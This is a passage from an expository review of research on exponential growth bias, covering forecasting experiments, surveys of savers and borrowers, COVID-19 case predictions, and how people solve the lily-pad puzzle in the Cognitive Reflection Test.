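On this account, people use a quadratic only occasionally, by mistake, when the data are noisy, whereas in Jones's theory everyone uses one. This account also doesn't explain the older results. The pollution index had no noise apart from rounding, the question about 974 cases showed no curve, and β was only 0.04 in the early experiments with graphs. Some of this conflict may come from how far people had to extrapolate. When people answer by pointing, the answer has to fit on the display, but the pollution index had to rise to about 150 times the last value shown.

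### Taking the average outcome for the typical one

If people add where they should multiply, some of their forecasts should come out too high. Ensthaler, Nottmeyer and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden skewness*, tested this with random growth. They described several securities to 127 students in Berlin. One started at a price of 100 and, in each of twelve periods, either gained 70 per cent or lost 60 per cent with equal probability. The students had to name the most likely final price. A computer then simulated 100 final prices, and a student could win 20 euros if at least one fell within 1 of their answer.

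One gain and one loss together multiply the price by 1.7 × 0.4, or 0.68, in either order. The most likely result is six of each, which leaves 100 × 0.68^6, or 9.89. This is also the median, the middle outcome when all possible outcomes are ranked by price. The average is far higher, at 179.59, because a few lucky runs end at very high prices. Twelve gains in a row, which has a one in 4,096 chance, would bring the price to 58,262. Someone who adds the percentages gets an average gain of 5% of the starting price per period, and so expects 160 as both the average and the typical price.

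Each student judged two of four securities:

| Change in each period | Typical final price | Answer from adding | What students said |
|---|---|---|---|
| +70% or −60% | 9.89 | 160 | 87% too high |
| +40% or −30% | 88.58 | 160 | 70% too high |
| +7.5% or +2.5% | 178.97 | 160 | 57% too low |
| +80% or +10% | 6,025 | 640 | 89% too low |

Adding predicts the direction of the error in every row, though in the third row the students' answers did not differ reliably from the correct one. Other explanations fail in at least one row. A reluctance to name large numbers would not explain why half the students put the first security at twelve times its typical price or more. Mistaking the average for the typical price is not a sufficient explanation either. A student who compounded the average correctly and made only that mistake would have said about 8,640 for the last security, which is too high,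 but nearly everybody was too low. Ensthaler and colleagues rest their case more on the direction of the errors than on the exact figures from their additive model, and they do not claim that the model describes the precise decision process.

The error also persisted when another group judged the first security over five rounds and saw sample results after each. In the last round, 86 per cent still put the median too high. In a London experiment with 140 periods, at least 79 per cent of students overestimated the median in every round, although they had calculators. Cordes, Foltice and Langer, in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, separate arithmetic problems, which a calculator can overcome, from conceptual ones, which it cannot. The London result looks conceptual, since a calculator doesn't help someone who doesn't think to multiply a gain by a loss. When Ensthaler and colleagues set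 out the possible results after two periods and pointed out the asymmetry, the error shrank a good deal.

### Growth that levels off

All these accounts treat a low forecast as a mistake. There is a respectable defence of it, which is that real growth rarely continues at the same rate for long. Bacteria run out of food, and a new product runs out of people who have not yet bought it. The standard description of such growth is the logistic curve, in which a quantity y changes at the rate

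r × y × (1 − y / K)

Here r is the rate of unhindered growth and K is the carrying capacity, the level at which growth stops. While y is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and the growth is practically exponential. As y approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero. From a starting value y₀, the quantity after time t is

y = K / (1 + (K / y₀ − 1) × e^(−rt))

Suppose that the outbreak of 974 cases can infect at most a million people:

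| Day | 26 per cent a day without limit | With a ceiling of one million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,800 | 9,700 |
| 20 | 99,000 | 90,000 |
| 30 | 999,000 | 500,000 |
| 40 | 10.1 million | 910,000 |

For the first ten days the columns differ by about 1 per cent, which nobody could detect in real case counts. A forecaster with only those days of data cannot tell from them where the ceiling is, and has to rely on knowledge of how outbreaks usually go.

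The early COVID-19 figures for the United States show how a low forecast can be sensible. Fansher, Adkins and colleagues (2022), in *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID-19?*, begin with 75 reported cases on 1 March 2020 and 7,038 on 18 March, and ask how many there would be on later dates up to 8 April. Cases grew by 31 per cent a day between the first two dates, and at that rate would have reached 1.9 million by 8 April. The actual number of confirmed cases was roughly 430,000. Someone who forecast half a million in mid-March would have been nearly right, though the standard used in the pollution problem would count that answer as badly biased. Much of the slowdown came from people changing their behaviour, but a forecaster may reasonably expect that too.

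### What experience teaches people to expect

People's forecasts of many kinds of trend are too low when a series rises and too high when it falls, which psychologists call trend damping. Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, compared three explanations. People may start from the last value and adjust too little for the trend. Their forecasts may drift towards the average of the trends they have seen in the same experiment. Or they may have learned outside the laboratory that trends tend to flatten.

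In the first of three experiments, 793 online volunteers saw graphs of invented sales figures, each with fifty points, and marked where the next eight would fall. The curves followed powers of time rather than exponentials, and some sped up while others slowed down. People overshot the trend when a series was shallow or already slowing down, which they would not do if they merely adjusted too little. Their forecasts were also influenced by the other series in the session. In the third experiment each person saw only one series, and people still damped trends and sometimes overshot them, so the mixture of trends in the session cannot be the whole cause. Harvey and Reimers conclude that people expect the degree of growth that is usual in their surroundings, and shift their forecasts for steeper and shallower trends towards it.

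The question is still open, as Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Anchoring Model*, describe damping as anchoring on the average of recent values and adjusting too little. Overshooting is hard to explain on that view. Harvey and Reimers also have evidence that damping is good practice, whatever causes people to do it. Statisticians who tested computer forecasts on 1,001 real series, from business and elsewhere, found that damping the trend improved the longer-range forecasts, and a later comparison on 3,003 series had the same result. This research also suggested that noisier series need more damping.

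Ciccione and colleagues attribute the low answers on noisy exponential graphs to misperception, but that last finding allows another explanation. Someone unsure which curve produced the dots might sensibly rely more on how curves usually behave, and so forecast lower. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from the answers alone, and both could be partly true.

Studies of function learning test more directly which curves people expect. Participants see pairs of inputs and outputs, one at a time, then predict the output for a new input. According to the summary in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025), people learn rising straight lines more easily than falling lines or curves, and they tend to answer too low beyond the range they have practised. *The Human Kernel* (2015) found that people also favour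 smoother or simpler functions when they extend a plotted curve.

Jagadish and colleagues suspected that these habits match how quantities are usually related in the world. They had a language model write about 10,000 everyday prediction problems, such as estimating someone's weight from the calories they eat. About 75 per cent of the relationships were linear and 12 per cent exponential. A neural network trained on the problems developed much the same preferences as people, including the low answers beyond the practised range. The language model had learned from human writing, however, so its problems may reflect people's expectations as well as real relationships. Jagadish and colleagues also compared the problems with real data sets and found a similar pattern.

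If straight lines really outnumber exponentials by six to one, guessing a line makes sense while the evidence is unclear. But data only ten times as likely under an exponential as under a line would change the odds from 75 to 12 for the line to 120 to 75 against it. The series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 is far from a straight line, so a preference for lines can justify a low answer to the pollution problem only if the person also expects the rise to slow down.

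### When the problem fixes the rate

A low forecast can be sensible when the forecaster has to judge whether growth will continue, but not when the problem fixes the rate. A deposit at a fixed rate of interest has no carrying capacity, so someone who expects it to level off has misunderstood how the deposit grows.

The outbreak question is a little less clear because it gives a growth rate of 26 per cent a day without stating that the rate will continue, so a reader might expect a slowdown. But 15,000 would be the right answer on a logistic curve only if the outbreak levelled off at about 15,200 cases, and few people can have had such a low ceiling in mind. Schonger and Sele also gave other students the same growth as a doubling time, and those students' answers were much higher. Expecting the outbreak to slow should have lowered both groups' answers alike.

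Questions about the past are another test, because they don't require people to guess whether growth will slow down. In March 2020, participants in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average estimates rose almost in a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Not knowing the counts may explain some of this, but it doesn't by itself explain why the line was so straight.

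The defence that people expect growth to level off applies least well to the securities in *Hidden skewness*. A computer generated the prices by a rule that the students knew, and they could win money for a good answer. Nothing in that rule could make the growth level off, yet 89 per cent of the students answered too low for the security that gained either 80 or 10 per cent. An expectation of levelling off also cannot explain why their answers for the first security were so far above its typical price.

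A habit learned from real trends may still contribute to errors on problems where it does not apply. Keren's comparison of Canadians and Israelis suggests this. Both groups had to assume that the stated inflation rate would continue, so past experience was irrelevant to the correct answer. Yet the Israelis, who had lived through high inflation, came closer to it. A second test of Israelis, after the country had changed its currency, confirmed their smaller error.

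## Surveys of savers, borrowers and people in an epidemic

Experience of high inflation seems to have helped the Israelis in Keren's comparison a little. Most adults have some experience of loans and savings, and misjudging either costs them money, so they might also do better than students forecasting an imaginary pollution index. Surveys of the public show whether they do, and whether people who misjudge growth borrow more and save less. Such a link doesn't prove that the misjudgment is the cause. To find that out, researchers have to correct the error for a randomly chosen group and compare them with the rest.

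### The cost of a furniture loan

In 1983, interviewers for the Survey of Consumer Finances, a national survey of American households, asked people to imagine buying a room of furniture for $1,000 and paying the dealer in twelve monthly instalments. They asked how much the furniture would cost in total, including all charges, and what interest rate those payments implied. The total a person gave determined the correct interest rate, so the second question had a right answer even though the first did not. In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, Stango and Zinman (2009) measured each household's bias by comparing the rate it stated with the rate its total implied.

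Suppose someone says $1,200, which means a $200 charge on a $1,000 debt. The interest rate is about 35 per cent, because each monthly payment of $100 reduces the debt, which averages about $570 over the year. The simple answer, $200 divided by the original $1,000, is 20 per cent. In the survey, 98 per cent of people named too low a rate. In *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, an early draft that uses only the 1983 answers, Stango and Zinman also tried counting the simple answer as correct. About three quarters of people still named a lower rate.

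More biased households borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar households. In the draft, about half of credit card holders carried a balance at least sometimes. People whose stated rate was off by more than ten percentage points were six or seven percentage points more likely to do so, after adjustment for income, assets, education, occupation and other differences.

McKenzie and Liersch (2011), in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth*, doubt that the gap measures a failure to grasp exponential growth, because forgetting that the debt shrinks could also produce it. The furniture example supports them. Each payment covers that month's interest in full, so no interest is charged on interest, and the whole difference between 20 and 35 per cent comes from the shrinking debt. Stango and Zinman show mathematically that people who underestimate exponential growth would also name too low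 a rate, but nobody can tell from the answers which mistake a household made.

The size of the gap also depends mostly on the first answer, the expected total cost. In the draft, the most accurate group expected the furniture to cost $1,107 on average and the least accurate expected $1,680, while the average interest rate named was between 13 and 18 per cent in every group. Stango and Zinman suspect that people simply named a familiar market rate. Households with a large measured bias therefore usually expected credit to be expensive, and some may have expected this because they had paid high rates before.

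Later work by Stango and Zinman on laws that make lenders disclose interest rates gives better evidence that the error costs people money. People with larger errors had been paying higher rates than other borrowers, and the difference narrowed once regulators enforced disclosure. The result held when comparing loans that the same household had taken from lenders facing different enforcement, so lasting differences between households, such as income or caution, are unlikely to explain it.

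### A paid quiz for the general public

Levy and Tasoff asked about compounding more directly. They recruited 569 adults from a panel chosen to represent American households. In one question, asset A starts at $100 and grows by 10 per cent each period, asset B does not grow, and participants had to say what B must be worth to equal A after 20 periods. The right answer is $673, and someone who adds $10 every period says $300. People answered online within a week, could use any tool or ask anyone for help, and earned up to 80 cents for each of ten answers.

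Levy and Tasoff used the ten answers to estimate each person's accuracy on the scale in their formula, where 0 means treating interest as simple and 1 means compounding it correctly. The median was 0.53, with a third of people at 0 and only 4 per cent at 1. Accuracy was unrelated to age or education, so people had apparently learned little about compounding from decades of handling money.

One question involved two assets that grew at the same rate, one for ten periods and the other for nine, so people only needed to work out one period's interest to answer it. Only 19 per cent got it right, though 74 per cent could work out one period's interest when asked directly. Like Kahneman and Tversky's squash players, many people knew the rule they needed but didn't see that it applied.

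Levy and Tasoff could match 296 of the participants to financial details that the panel had collected separately. After adjusting for income, age, education, sex, household size and state, they estimated that a fully accurate person had 55 to 90 per cent more in savings and investments than a fully biased one, depending on how they weighted the sample. These estimates are imprecise, and the margin of error around the lower one runs from about 9 to 120 per cent.

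Levy and Tasoff warn that the link may not be causal, and that it could run the other way. People with money in the bank may learn about compounding by watching it happen. The quiz may also have measured diligence. The 6 per cent who reported using an online calculator averaged 0.84, and people who take trouble over a quiz may take trouble over their savings too. The survey's only randomised part tested a remedy, not the effect on wealth. Levy and Tasoff showed some participants a graph of growing balances from which they could almost read off some of the answers, but it made no measurable difference.

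### How much people would pay for the answer

People who know they are bad at compounding can ask an adviser. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, Levy and Tasoff (2016) tested whether people know this about themselves. The participants, 96 college students in California, had no calculators or phones and could earn up to $25 for an accurate answer. Before answering, they said how much they would pay to see the correct answer to each question.

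Students without help earned an average of $11.33 per question, so the correct answer was worth about $13.67 to them. They offered $5.70 for it, as if they expected to earn more than $19 on their own. Overall, 86 per cent offered too little, and those with the largest errors tended to overrate themselves most. If the same is true outside the laboratory, the people who most need advice are the least likely to pay for it. The students also offered about $4.50 for a spreadsheet, although it did not significantly raise their earnings. Cordes and colleagues likewise found that people overrate their intuitive estimates yet pay too much for a calculator.

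### Forty years of saving

Saving for retirement involves regular deposits, whose growth is harder to judge than that of a single sum. McKenzie and Liersch asked 99 students in San Diego how much someone would have after depositing $400 a month for 40 years at 10 per cent interest. The correct answer is more than $2.3 million. The median estimate was $223,000 among students who had to guess and $211,200 among those with a calculator.

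Most of the students with calculators gave exactly $211,200, and it is unusually clear how they reached this wrong answer. They added up the deposits, which come to $192,000, and added 10 per cent once. Even simple interest on each deposit would give about $586,000, so no value between 0 and 1 in Levy and Tasoff's formula fits these answers.

In another experiment, students compared two workers who will both retire in 40 years. One saves $100 a month from the start, while the other waits 20 years and then saves $300 a month. At 10 per cent interest the early saver retires with $584,000 and the late saver with $227,000, but only 30 per cent of the students who saw that rate thought the early saver would have more. The late saver would have to save $773 a month to catch up, but the median estimate was $200.

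McKenzie and Liersch also asked these 100 students to explain compound interest. The 37 who explained it correctly did hardly any better than the rest on the question about the two workers. They had remembered what compound interest is but had not worked out what it would do over 40 years.

Students have little experience of saving, so McKenzie and Liersch also ran an experiment with 250 employees of a large American company. They randomly chose some to see their current retirement balance and others to see a projection of it at age 65. Interest in saving more went up for 41 per cent of those who saw the projection and 27 per cent of those who saw the current balance. But the average increase in interest did not differ significantly between the groups, and employees who report more interest may not increase their contributions.

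### Experiments with real savings

*Financial Illiteracy and Pension Contributions* (Song and Van Nieuwerburgh, 2020) reports a field experiment in rural China in which explaining compound interest raised people's actual pension contributions by roughly 40 per cent. The increase was larger among people who underestimated compound interest than among those who overestimated it. This fits the idea that the explanation worked by correcting their error, since a general push to save should have affected both groups alike. Levy and Tasoff note that the explanation took place face to face and came with financial advice, which may have helped.

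Goda, Manchester and Sojourner mailed people in the United States projections of their retirement income, along with information about enrolling in a savings plan (*What Will My Account Really Be Worth?*). People who received both were more likely to change their contributions. But a projection already includes the effect of compounding, so people can act on it without understanding compounding any better.

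Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effect of a Low Cost Online Financial Education Program*, used short stories to teach older people about compound interest, inflation and spreading risk, and surveyed them twice, eight months apart. The compound interest story improved knowledge in the short term, but the story about spreading risk worked best, both then and later. Clark and colleagues measured knowledge and signs of financial distress, so the results don't show whether people saved more.

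Evidence on borrowing is less direct. In *Interest Rate Misperception in the Credit Card Market*, Han and Yin (2023) observed that few studies had tested whether beliefs about the cost of debt affect how much people borrow.

### Counting coronavirus cases

In March 2020 almost everyone had a reason to care about exponential growth, and the figures were in the news every day. Lammers, Crusius and Gast recruited Americans online for the three studies in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*. In the first, participants estimated the number of US cases over the previous five days. Their estimates were too high for the earlier days and too low for the later ones, so the growth they estimated was 45.7 per cent below the actual growth.

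Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, perhaps because they followed different news. People who gave the right counts may have remembered them from a news report, so the errors are more informative than the right answers. People who were merely complacent about the virus would have guessed too low for every day, but conservatives guessed even higher than liberals for the first three days.

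To test a correction, the second study had about half of the participants, chosen at random, first read three sentences. These warned that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and stated that US cases were doubling every three days. Those participants' estimates curved upwards more than the control group's, and they supported social distancing more. But the control group had not read the doubling time, so some of the extra support may have come from learning how fast the virus was spreading rather than from understanding exponential growth better.

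The third study avoids this problem because it gave every participant the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time. Participants then estimated the number 15 days later, when it would be 32 times as high. One group estimated only that number, while the other first estimated the numbers after 3, 6, 9 and 12 days. The second group's final estimates were 173 per cent higher, and its members were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown. Forecasting each year in turn had not helped in Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiment, but here each step matched the doubling time, so people only had to double the last number.

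Lammers and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, so the steps caused the higher estimates and the greater support. It is less certain that the estimates caused the support. In their statistical analysis, the estimates accounted for the effect on support, but they did not assign the estimates at random, and working through the growth step by step may also have made the epidemic more frightening. They measured support immediately afterwards and did not track what people did later.

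Living through an outbreak did not obviously improve people's forecasts. In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures related to COVID-19*, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2021) found more bias among people from countries further into the epidemic, though those countries differ in many other ways. Showing people the earlier data as numbers instead of a graph reduced the bias, as the early series experiments would suggest.

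### Four ways to correct a forecast

Banerjee and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation*, compared several corrections in one randomised experiment with 700 online workers in India. Five of the groups were told that a real but unnamed country (the US) had 338 cases on day 0, 1,312 on day 5 and 4,661 on day 10, and had to predict the number on day 35.

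| What participants did or saw | Average prediction for day 35 |
|---|---|
| Predicted day 35 directly | 33,325 |
| Predicted in five-day steps | 118,844 |
| Steps, with the true number after each | 495,668 |
| Steps, with the true number shown on a graph | 500,233 |
| Steps, with a forecast range from a model | 480,460 |
| Actual number | 556,676 |

The last three corrections seem to remove the error almost completely, but they also made the task much easier. When the two feedback groups predicted day 35, they had already seen the true figure for day 30 and had to predict only five days ahead. The last group was given a range meant to contain the answer. Banerjee and Majumdar also averaged the error over the separate steps, and by that measure all three groups still guessed too low.

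The actual number of cases was also lower than exponential growth would have produced. Cases rose by a factor of about 3.55 between day 5 and day 10, and five more rises of that size would have brought them to 2.6 million, so someone who extended the growth perfectly would have predicted nearly five times the actual number. Only the group that worked in steps without further help gives a clean test of a correction, and its average prediction was still barely a fifth of the actual number.

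Participants could also invest up to 50 cents in the country's stock market. Those who received a correction invested less and were gloomier about the economy, and Banerjee and Majumdar conclude that this happened because their forecasts of the epidemic had improved. The comparison with the first group is weak evidence for this, because that group made a single 25-day investment while the others made several five-day investments. The feedback groups also invested less than the group that only worked in steps, which had the same investment choices. But the feedback groups had also seen the true case numbers, which were bad news whether or not they improved anyone's forecasts.

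### Good savers who don't understand compounding

Even a reliable link between bias and behaviour would not show what any one person understands, because people can save well without thinking about compounding. Some follow advice, and in Stango and Zinman's data the more biased households used financial advice more and gained more from it. Others save because their employer automatically enrolled them in a pension plan, which a 2006 law made easier for American companies to do.

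A person who understands compounding may still save very little. Song (2012), presenting the Chinese experiment, listed distrust of the government and a shortage of cash among the reasons farmers might put little into their pensions. At the American company, more than two thirds of the employees wanted to save more before McKenzie and Liersch showed them any figures.

The same is true in an epidemic, when people may stay at home because the law requires it or because their workplace has closed. Much of the evidence on epidemics concerns what people say in experiments. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* (Berg, Lungu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed research on how people misjudge the growth of infectious diseases, and nearly all the studies it included were experiments.

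People who underestimate growth could save too much, rather than too little, if they act on their estimates. McKenzie and Liersch asked students how much money they would need at retirement, and then how much they would have to save each month to reach that sum at 10 per cent interest. More than nine in ten overestimated the monthly amount.

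## The lily-pad puzzle and how people solve it

Someone can understand compounding and still give bad answers to questions about savings and epidemics, because those questions take a lot of arithmetic. The best-known puzzle about doubling takes very little. A patch of lily pads on a lake doubles in size every day and takes 48 days to cover the whole lake. How long does it take to cover half? Many people say 24 days, but the answer is 47.

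### One step back from a full lake

On day 48 the patch covers the whole lake. It doubled during the last day, so on day 47 it covered half. The solver doesn't need to know the lake's area or the patch's starting size.

On day 24 the patch has 24 doublings to go, so it covers 1/2^24 of the lake, or one part in 16,777,216. On a lake of one square kilometre, that is slightly less than the area of a sheet of A4 paper. Even on day 40 the patch covers 1/256 of the lake, about 0.4 per cent.

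People may answer 24 because they imagine steady growth, which would cover half the lake in half the time. They may also see the word "half" and divide 48 by two without thinking about growth. Cresswell and Speelman (2020), in *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?*, attribute the error to people concentrating on the numbers and ignoring the exponential pattern. An answer of 24 is therefore weaker evidence of exponential growth bias than it seems.

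The answer 24 would be correct if the patch followed a logistic curve, rising from a trace of cover on day 0 to almost complete cover on day 48. Such a curve is symmetrical, so it passes the halfway mark on day 24. Real plants that run out of room grow more like this. *An Alternative Correct Answer to the Cognitive Reflection Test* (2021) points out that not even Victoria, the fastest-growing water lily, could grow as fast as the patch in the puzzle. A single pad of 100 square centimetres that doubled daily for 48 days would cover 2.8 million square kilometres, more than the Mediterranean. But the puzzle states that the patch doubles every day, so the solver has to set aside any knowledge of real ponds.

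A right answer is also narrow evidence, because the solver only has to undo one doubling. The puzzle doesn't require judging how large something becomes, which is where people went wrong with the pollution index. Somebody could answer 47 and still believe that the patch covers a tenth of the lake on day 24. The main studies of the puzzle can't show how common this is, because they didn't also give the same people a series to continue. Solving the puzzle and judging growth may not go together. Among McKenzie and Liersch's students, those who could explain compound interest were hardly any better at judging its effect over 40 years.

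### The Cognitive Reflection Test

The puzzle owes its fame to a three-question test that the psychologist Frederick, in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005), put together to study how people make decisions. Another of the questions has become even better known:

A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat is $1.00 dearer than the ball. What is the price of the ball?

Most people say 10 cents. But the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so

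x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

and x is 0.05, or 5 cents. The remaining question states that 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets and asks how long 100 machines would take to make 100. The answer is 5 minutes, though many people say 100.

Each question has a lure, a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. Only 17 per cent of the 3,428 people in Frederick's original study got all three right. The lily-pad question is the easiest of the three. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, an essay on an online forum, cites an analysis of 118 studies in which 48 per cent of people solved the lily pads, 40 per cent the widgets and 32 per cent the bat and ball.

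The usual explanation of these results is that people think in two ways, which Kahneman made famous as System 1 and System 2. The first is fast and effortless, and it produces the answer 24. People may then use the second, which is slower and more demanding, to check that answer, notice that it doesn't fit with daily doubling, and work out 47. On this account, people who say 24 have mostly failed to check, and a right answer is a sign of reflection, which is how the Cognitive Reflection Test got its name.

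Frederick argued that on the bat-and-ball question, catching the error is almost the same as solving the problem, because nearly everyone who avoids answering 10 cents says 5 cents. This is less true of the lily-pad puzzle. In *Slower is not always better*, Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017) gave the test to 391 British undergraduates who did not already know it. Of those who avoided the intuitive wrong answer to the bat-and-ball question, 89 per cent got it right, compared with 77 per cent for the lily-pad puzzle.

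If the two-process account is correct, answering 47 should take longer than answering 24, people in a hurry should rarely be right, and people who think aloud should mention 24 before they reach 47.

### How long the answers take

Stupple and colleagues timed their students from the moment each question appeared until they submitted an answer.

| Answer | Bat and ball: students | Median time | Lily pads: students | Median time |
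|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 117 | 35 seconds | 163 | 28 seconds |
| Lure | 259 | 19 seconds | 179 | 25 seconds |
| Other wrong answer | 15 | 27 seconds | 49 | 51 seconds |

The bat-and-ball times fit the prediction well. For the lily-pad puzzle, the three-second difference between right and lured answers could easily be chance. Students who answered it faster also tended to score better on the whole test, the opposite of what the account implies.

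Stupple and colleagues suggest that the lily-pad puzzle is an insight problem, one that becomes easy once the solver looks at it in the right way. Working backwards from the full lake takes almost no calculation. The slowest group may have calculated forwards from day 1, which can take a long time and lead nowhere.

Jimenez, Rodriguez-Lara and colleagues (2017) found in *Thinking fast, thinking badly* that wrong answers to the test came faster than right ones. But that result covers the whole test, and a large difference on the bat-and-ball problem could produce it even if there were no difference on the lily-pad problem.

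Students who gave the tempting wrong answer, 24, also took rather long for a snap judgment. They spent 25 seconds on the puzzle, and reading one of this length takes perhaps seven. Stupple and colleagues offer several explanations. Some of these students may have sensed that 24 was wrong but failed to find anything better, while others may have spent the time persuading themselves that it was right. Either explanation would mean that the students did some thinking before they answered.

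### Answering before there is time to think

The two-response test shows more directly what comes to mind first. Participants read a problem and answer within a few seconds while remembering something, such as a pattern of dots. The deadline and the memory task are meant to prevent deliberate calculation. Participants then answer the same problem with no time limit and nothing to remember. If right answers depend on slow correction, they should appear almost entirely at the second attempt.

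The psychologist Valerie Thompson and colleagues were using this two-response design by 2011. In the four experiments reported in *Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017), most people who ended up right had been right from the start. But these early studies used logic and probability problems, not the questions on Frederick's test. *The Smart System 1* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) then reported seven studies on the bat-and-ball problem, which textbooks use to illustrate correction. According to *Tell Us What You Really Think* (Byrd, Joseph and colleagues, 2023), two-response research has found that 67 per cent of the people who were right after deliberating had already been right under pressure.

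The two-thirds figure covers only the people who succeed, and few do. *Does the Cognitive Reflection Test Work with Chinese College Students?* (2024) lists success rates of 27.3, 17.8 and 23.8 per cent for three of Bago's bat-and-ball studies. If about 23 per cent of participants end up right, and two thirds of those were right at once, only some 15 per cent saw the answer immediately. Most people give the lure, 10 cents, and stay with it. In 2023 Frederick and Andrew Meyer published 59 studies of the problem with more than 73,000 participants. Byrd's *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* reports that nearly half of the online participants kept to 10 cents even after being told it was wrong. An earlier draft by Meyer, Frederick and another colleague put the figure at 13 per cent, so the strength of the lure depends on who is answering and how.

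For the lily pads the evidence is thinner. Burič and Konrádová (2021), in *Mindware Instantiation as a Predictor of Logical Intuitions in Cognitive Reflection Test*, gave 908 students and graduates in Slovakia five problems, including reworded versions of all three of Frederick's with different numbers. Participants chose from three options, had seven seconds for the first answer and had to remember a pattern of dots. Their two answers compared as follows:

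| First answer | Final answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 28% |
| Wrong | Right | 25% |
| Right | Wrong | 9% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 37% |

Just over half of the right final answers had been right at first, and the rest were corrections. The split was much more even than in the bat-and-ball studies, so reflection may account for many of the right answers. The figures pool all five problems, so they do not show how often people got the lily-pad puzzle right at first.

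The table also calls for caution because it covers only 1,125 of the 4,540 possible pairs of answers (908 people, five problems each). Burič and Konrádová left out cases in which the first answer came too late or the participant got the dots wrong. People who can read a problem, answer it and remember a pattern in seven seconds may well be quicker thinkers than the rest, which would make right first answers look more common than they are.

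Some of the right first answers must also have been guesses. Burič and Konrádová reply that guessers would have chosen the three options equally often, whereas 38 per cent of first answers were right, 51 per cent were the lure and 11 per cent were the third option. This shows that not all the first answers were guesses, but a third of them could have been. If those guesses were spread evenly, they would account for every choice of the third option and for 11 of the 38 percentage points of right answers. Guessing would account for more of the right answers if the guessers had already ruled out the third option.

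The pressure also caused wrong answers. Participants saw some versions in which the tempting answer was correct, and nearly a quarter of their first answers to those were wrong. So when someone gives a wrong answer first and then a right one, they may have needed more time to read the question rather than to resist the tempting answer.

Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys (2020) ran two more studies with the two-response method and found that, on problems with a lure, ability mainly predicted a correct first answer. It was more weakly linked to correcting a wrong one, although that is usually assumed to be why more able people do better on these problems.

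De Neys concludes in *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* that psychologists should stop assigning one kind of answer exclusively to intuition and another exclusively to deliberation. This modest claim seems fair. It does not require that most right answers be quick, which Meyer and Frederick still doubt. According to Byrd, both sides agree that people sometimes answer correctly without reflection, but disagree about how often and by what process.

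### What people say while they solve it

In a think-aloud study, *The cognitive reflection test revisited*, Szaszi, Szollosi and colleagues (2017) recorded people saying whatever went through their minds as they worked on Frederick's three questions. In 77 per cent of the cases that ended in a right answer, the person had begun with that answer or with a line of thought that led to it. Of those who answered wrongly, 39 per cent had reconsidered their first response.

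The 77 per cent figure fits poorly with the idea that people succeed by correcting a lure, but it does not show that they succeed without effort. As an example of a correct start, *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* quotes a person who says that the problem is an equation and calls the price of the ball x. This is slow, explicit reasoning that never involved the answer 10 cents. Szaszi and colleagues therefore count people who saw the answer together with people who started working it out correctly.

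Byrd and colleagues looked for reflection itself, using a different test whose questions have tempting wrong answers but need almost no arithmetic. One question is what place a runner is in after passing the person in second place. Many people say first, but the answer is second. Raters listened to the recordings for signs of reflection, either reconsidering an answer or giving a reason for or against one.

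The first study recorded 47 people on and around a university campus, and the second recorded 102 people online. Between 20 and 32 per cent of right answers came without any sign of reflection, and between 24 and 29 per cent of lured answers came with signs of it. So the standard interpretation, that right answers show reflection and lured answers show a lack of it, was correct about three times out of four on these verbal questions. Byrd says that in think-aloud research more widely, up to 80 per cent of right answers come without reflection, with the highest rates on the bat-and-ball problem.

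Recordings can miss reasoning that participants don't voice, so someone who says only "second" counts as unreflective but may have had a reason. The raters in the first study also agreed only moderately about what they heard. None of these figures is for the lily-pad puzzle alone, and the verbal test does not include that puzzle.

Written explanations can reveal just as much about how people reason. One man who took Frederick's test on paper answered the lily-pad question with "1 day", explaining that the question did not specify which half of the lake it meant and that the second half takes only one day to fill. The researchers had been recording only whether answers were right, so they would have counted his as an ordinary mistake. His explanation showed that he understood the doubling, whereas many people who answer 47 give no such evidence.

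### From beginners to mathematics professors

If the right answer depends on knowing something about doubling, people who have studied more mathematics should solve the puzzle more often. Cresswell and Speelman gave it, along with ten other reasoning problems, to 197 people at a highly ranked Australian university. The participants had no calculators or time limit.

| Group | Number | Right (47) | Lure (24) |
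|---|---|---|---|
| First-year students with weak school mathematics | 62 | 55% | 29% |
| First-year students with fair to good school mathematics | 27 | 78% | 11% |
| First-year advanced mathematics students | 34 | 85% | 3% |
| Second-year advanced mathematics students | 44 | 82% | 9% |
| Research academics in mathematics | 30 | 100% | 0% |

The lure becomes less common down the table and almost disappears near the bottom. Even the weakest group did better than the average in the analysis of 118 studies, probably because the university is selective. All the academics solved the lily-pad puzzle, but 10 per cent of them did not give the right answer to the bat-and-ball problem.

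It is less clear whether studying mathematics caused the improvement. People who are good at such puzzles are more likely to choose mathematics and to stay in it. Cresswell and Speelman mention an earlier study that tested 16-year-olds twice, a year apart, and found no difference on the reflection test between those taking mathematics and those taking English literature. The academics were also about twice the students' age, so they had had many more years to come across the puzzle. Cresswell and Speelman asked about prior exposure but could not use the answers, because some participants confused having seen these problems with being used to puzzles in general.

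People with more training took somewhat longer to complete the questionnaire. Cresswell and Speelman suggest that they had a habit of pausing to think. The longer times support the idea that they reflected on their answers, but they cover all eleven problems, and nobody recorded the time spent on the lily-pad puzzle separately.

### Reflection, numeracy or practice

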